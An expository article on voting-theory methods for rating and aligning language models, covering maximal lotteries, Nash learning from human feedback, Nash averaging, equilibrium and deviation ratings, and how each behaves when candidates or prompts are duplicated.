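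In a two-player game, each player names a candidate without seeing the other's choice. Their scores depend on how judges voted between the two candidates. If 64% preferred the first player's candidate and 36% the second's, the first player wins 28 points and the second loses 28. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

A player who always names a Condorcet winner never loses points. In the 100-judge example, A wins 20 points against B, wins 10 against C and ties with itself. In a cycle, every candidate loses to some other candidate, so an opponent can beat a player who always names the same one. Picking a candidate at random is safer. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for this random pick that loses no points on average, whatever the opponent names.

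At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently. Linear programming is a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them independently in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). Researchers in several fields have rediscovered them since.

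The cycle in Procaccia and colleagues' proof is small enough to solve by hand. In it, a beats b by 28 points, b beats c by 28, and c beats a by 10. If p(a), p(b) and p(c) are the lottery's probabilities, its average points are:

- 10 × p(c) − 28 × p(b) if the opponent names a
- 28 × p(a) − 28 × p(c) if the opponent names b
- 28 × p(b) − 10 × p(a) if the opponent names c

None of these can be negative, so 10 × p(c) ≥ 28 × p(b) ≥ 10 × p(a) ≥ 10 × p(c). The chain starts and ends with the same value, so all its terms must be equal. That makes a and c each 2.8 times as likely as b, with probabilities of 42.4% for a, 15.2% for b and 42.4% for c.

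If we add c′, an exact copy of c, the conditions stay the same except that p(c) + p(c′) replaces p(c) everywhere. The two copies can split the 42.4% in any way, but their total can't change.

| | a | b | c and its copy | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate before copying | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% | a |
| Average win rate after copying | 51.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% each | b |
| Lottery before copying | 42.4% | 15.2% | 42.4% | a and c tie |
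| Lottery after copying | 42.4% | 15.2% | 42.4% in total | a and c tie |

These probabilities are hard to read as a ranking. Judges prefer b to c by 64% to 36%, yet c is almost three times as likely to be drawn. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so b has a low probability because a and c are nearly tied.

The lottery also gives up Borda's preference for broadly acceptable compromises. If A and B are the only candidates and 51% of judges prefer A, the lottery always picks A, even if the other 49% strongly dislike it.

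On one measure of welfare, though, the lottery has the best possible guarantee. Suppose each annotator values every answer between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley-Terry model, where η sets how strongly differences in value affect the votes. Halpern and colleagues divide the highest average value any policy could achieve by the average value the chosen policy achieves, so a lower ratio is better. When η is large, a maximal lottery has a worst-case ratio of at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio. Ordinary reward training without a KL penalty has a worst-case ratio of at least about η.

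### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already draws its answers at random, so a developer can train it towards a maximal lottery. Nash learning from human feedback does this by replacing a single score for each answer with a contest between two models. Let P(π beats π′) be the chance that an annotator prefers an answer from model π to one from model π′. The aim is to find the π with the highest value of

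minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

A margin is twice the win probability minus one, so for a single prompt this aim gives the maximal lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that it still does when some annotators are indifferent, as long as they pick at random.

Nobody can list every answer a language model might write, so developers approach the lottery through self-play. One such algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization, repeats three steps:

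1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. Each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others.
3. A reinforcement learning step makes the answers with high rewards more likely.

The reward is still an average win rate, but the opposing answers now come from the model being trained. If many versions of a weak answer are inflating B's reward, training makes those versions rarer, so B's advantage shrinks.

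Developers usually add a KL penalty here too. In the penalised game that Halpern and colleagues describe, an idea's final probability depends partly on how often the starting model expressed it, but not on how many different wordings the model used for it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach with Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and a prompt asking for its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 preference pairs from an imaginary population in which three in five people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the rest ranked them red, green, blue. This is the earlier example of teaming, with blue as A, red as B and green as B′.

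When the only options were red and blue, ordinary reward training and self-play each produced a model that almost always answered "blue". Adding green switched the reward-trained model to "red", while the self-play model still chose "blue". In another test, where the population's preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, but the reward-trained model always answered "green".

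The experiment used one-word answers, and its two training methods differed in more than the scoring rule. The self-play model used win rates taken directly from the dataset, while the ordinary model used a trained reward model. The researchers also drew a tenth of each self-play batch uniformly from the three colours, which isn't possible with open-ended text. But the average-win-rate theorem does predict the switch to red.

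### Does the lottery satisfy IIA?

In the colour test, nobody in the population ranks blue between red and green, so red and green are clones in Tideman's sense. Independence of clones is enough to explain why the maximal lottery stayed on blue. The test therefore supports a narrower claim than Maura-Rivero and colleagues' conclusion that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

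Adding an option that isn't a clone can change the lottery's probabilities for the existing options. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer the first option to the second, so the lottery always picks the first. Adding a third option that beats the first and loses to the second creates a cycle, and the lottery then gives each option a probability of 1/3. The second option's probability rises from 0 to 1/3, although no voter has changed their mind about the first two.

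The colour cycle has the same property. If any one colour were removed, a maximal lottery would always pick whichever of the other two the majority prefers.

The claim is true under a different definition, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues give in an appendix. That definition concerns how the group compares two lotteries. Whether the group prefers one lottery over red and blue to another depends only on how people compare red with blue, so green can't affect it. The best lottery can still change when green is added as an option.

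### Near-duplicates and near-ties

The protection against copies is also weaker when the copies aren't exact. Suppose 51% of judges prefer B to A, so the lottery always picks B. Someone then adds A′, a slightly improved version of A that every judge prefers to A. If 51% of judges prefer A′ to B, A′ becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, although only 2% of judges rank B between A′ and A.

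Switching to another voting rule wouldn't solve this. If A is removed, a majority prefers A′ to B, but if A′ is removed, a majority prefers B to A. Any rule that follows the majority between two options therefore picks A′ in the first case and B in the second. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that no such rule is independent of approximate clones, under either of two measures of closeness.

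Halpern and colleagues add that even arbitrarily close copies can shift a maximal lottery. This can happen when A and B are exactly tied, because a copy of A, A′, then needs only the slightest advantage to take all the probability. If there is only one maximal lottery before the copy is added, a close enough copy barely changes the totals, but it may have to be very close.

A small change in who votes can have the same effect. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which Model 3 beats Model 1. Within each group, every margin is 60 points. If 51% of users speak English, the lottery always picks Model 1. If 49% do, it picks Models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and Model 2 about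 1% of the time.

A developer who kept using Model 1 after such a jump might lose little. With 49% English speakers, Model 1 would still win 49.4% of comparisons with Model 3. But someone who read the probabilities as scores would think much more had changed.

### Nash averaging

A maximal lottery identifies the leading candidates but doesn't score the rest. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar game to rate AI agents. Two players each choose a mix of agents, and the payoff is the log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another mix. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its average log-odds of beating an agent drawn from the equilibrium mix.

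If an agent has a copy, the mix can divide the agent's weight between the two in many ways without changing any agent's rating. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads the weight most evenly, so that the method always gives the same mix. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and all the ordinary averages are zero. Adding a copy of C changes A's ordinary average to −1.15 and B's to +1.15, but all the Nash averages stay at zero.

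The method can remove duplicate tasks too. One player then chooses agents, and the other chooses the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues used this version to compare 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best AI agents of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary averages had favoured AI because many of the games suited it.

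When one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging's equilibrium mix contains only that agent, so every rating depends on results against it. This is a drawback because the best agent becomes the anchor, and o3 did worst in that role in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests.

### Equilibrium ratings

Chatbot Arena's scores depend on the prompts as well as the models, so a two-player game between models can't remove duplicate prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore use three players:

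- The king chooses a model and scores between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers its answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel chooses an opposing model and gets the reverse of the king's score. Choosing the same model as the king costs the rebel 1 point.
- The prompt player chooses a prompt and scores more when the judge has a stronger preference, whichever model wins.

A model's rating is how much the king would gain by always choosing it while the other players kept to the equilibrium. The king can't gain by leaving an equilibrium, so no rating is above zero. Models the king already uses are rated zero, and worse choices have negative ratings.

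With three players, choosing the most even equilibrium no longer removes the effect of copies, because duplicating an option can change which equilibrium is most even. Liu and colleagues instead use "affinity entropy", a measure of evenness that counts a group of identical options as one. Their search starts from a mix that gives every distinct option equal weight, however many copies it has. It then moves towards an equilibrium by gradually reducing the randomness in the players' choices.

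Liu and colleagues also calculate a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players can coordinate their choices. A mediator draws one choice for each player, and no player could do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice.

The test of these ratings used the 500 prompts in the original Arena-Hard benchmark and answers from 17 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, making 544,000 judgments in total. It was also one of the 17 models, and it ranked first.

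At first, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with only a few models one or two places higher or lower. The researchers then added copies of prompts, mostly ones on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply. After 500, it still ranked first under both equilibrium ratings, though it tied with two GPT-4 models in the coordinated version.

The theory already rules out an effect from exact copies, so this experiment mainly checks that the approximate calculation works. It also shows that affinity entropy is necessary, since the copies changed the rankings with ordinary entropy. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have favoured its own answers, which could explain why it came first but not why its equilibrium rank stayed the same when copies were added.

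Liu and colleagues also tested near-copies, made by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to each payoff. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 near-copies. But this noise is very small, since each payoff averages eight judgments and moving one judgment by a single step changes the payoff by about 0.06. Paraphrases of a real prompt could easily differ by more than that.

### Do Elo ratings encourage narrow models?

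Liu and colleagues used a simulation to study how a rating method might influence the models that developers build. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mix of those skills. One model's advantage over another on a prompt was the difference in their skill levels, weighted by the prompt's mix. At every step, the simulation added random improvements to a new model until it had the highest rating.

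Under Elo, a skill's value depends on its share of the average prompt. If prompts are 50% coding, 30% maths and 20% writing, an extra point of coding skill helps 2.5 times as much as an extra point of writing skill. Over 32 trials, the models' skills became steadily more concentrated. Adding the prompts that best separated the models, a common way to build benchmarks, increased this concentration.

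When new models and prompts had to do well on equilibrium ratings instead, the models' skills stayed more balanced. Once the leading models are all good at coding, another coding prompt doesn't separate them, so the equilibrium shifts to prompts that test other skills.

The simulation doesn't show that Elo has narrowed real models. The simulated developers optimized only for their rating, whereas a company also has customers and other benchmarks to consider. Liu and colleagues used a simulation because nobody can repeat the development of language models under a different leaderboard.

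### Deviation ratings

Equilibrium ratings still depend on choosing one equilibrium out of many. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid that choice. They also use coarse correlated equilibria, but they look for a unique set of ratings rather than a unique equilibrium. An option's rating is its deviation gain, meaning how much a player would gain on average by always choosing that option instead of following the mediator. The calculation has three steps:

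1. Find the distribution of choices that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that can't go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining options until each has a rating.

Several distributions may fit the final ratings, but the ratings are unique. A copy has the same deviation gain as the original under every distribution, so it adds no new condition. Splitting the original's weight between the copies doesn't change any other gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings are the same as Nash averages, apart from a constant.

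Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each chose a model and a third chose a task. Each model player's score was its model's result minus the other's, and the task player's score was the size of that difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place, and each was strong on a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at code generation, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising.

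The tie can sensibly be read to mean that none of the four is best at everything. A model that does at least as well as another in every situation can never get a lower rating. But a developer choosing one of the four would still need to decide which tasks matter most.

### What these ratings cost

Equilibrium and deviation ratings need results for every pair of models on every prompt. Chatbot Arena usually has one comparison per prompt, which is why Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead. Arena's November 2026 leaderboard had 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs. Comparing each pair once on each of 500 prompts would take about 45 million judgments.

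The linear programs for deviation ratings also become large. They have a variable for every combination of a prompt and two models, so the same example would have about 91 million. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but larger comparisons would be difficult.

The choice among equilibria can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which each player always makes the same choice, and together these use only five prompts. The king chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro in some, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in others, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in others. A leaderboard based on one of the Gemini 1.5 Flash equilibria would rate every model on a single request for a small Python function.

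They also compared 128 equilibria with mixed choices, each of which gave different ratings. Their method selects the one where players lose the least if they fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. This is a standard reason for choosing an equilibrium in game theory, but it isn't evidence that the resulting ranking is the most accurate.

Even the selected equilibrium depends heavily on a small set of prompts that separate the leading models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the same criticism of Nash averaging, which may rate agents on only a few tasks even when much more data is available. When a rating depends on fewer prompts, a few mistaken judgments can distort it more.

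### Should repeated prompts count?

Copied candidates don't affect a maximal lottery, but repeated prompts can, because every vote counts. If someone adds 250 copies of a prompt on which Gemini loses, Gemini's margins get worse and the lottery may change. Copies of prompts or models don't affect the three-player equilibrium and deviation ratings.

Marris and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring duplicates. Anyone can submit the same kind of prompt to Chatbot Arena many times, so a company's supporters could repeat the prompts that suit its model. The site's visitors also may not represent everyone who uses language models, so the most common prompts there may not be the most important ones elsewhere. Balduzzi and colleagues add that tasks that look different may test the same skill, and that removing duplicates by hand becomes impractical as benchmarks grow.

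But repetition can also show what people need. Suppose 900 people send an identical prompt asking for help with an email, and 100 send an identical question about a chess position. A rating that ignores copies must give the same result if those numbers are swapped. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that such a rating cannot give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes conflicts with the spirit of social choice theory, where each person's vote is supposed to count.

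Both sides can be right, because the same 250 prompts could come from one person or from 250 people. An operator may be able to use account records to tell which is the case, but the rating methods use only the table of results. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a compromise between counting every vote and ignoring how common each kind of prompt is. Their robust lottery divides voters into groups and looks for the mix of models with the best worst-case result as the groups' shares change. The analyst sets how far the shares can move, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the method uses the observed shares and gives an ordinary maximal lottery. At 1, the worst case covers every possible mix of groups, so the number of votes from each group no longer matters.

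On Arena data grouped by prompt language, the ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery split it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, allowing larger shifts raised the win rate for the worst-served group and slightly lowered it for the best-served groups.

The robust lottery resists weaker variants of a model as well as exact copies. Adding versions that never do better than the original against any opponent doesn't change the weight on other models, so a company can't gain by entering them. Repeated prompts within a language group still affect the result, though, and someone has to decide what the groups are.
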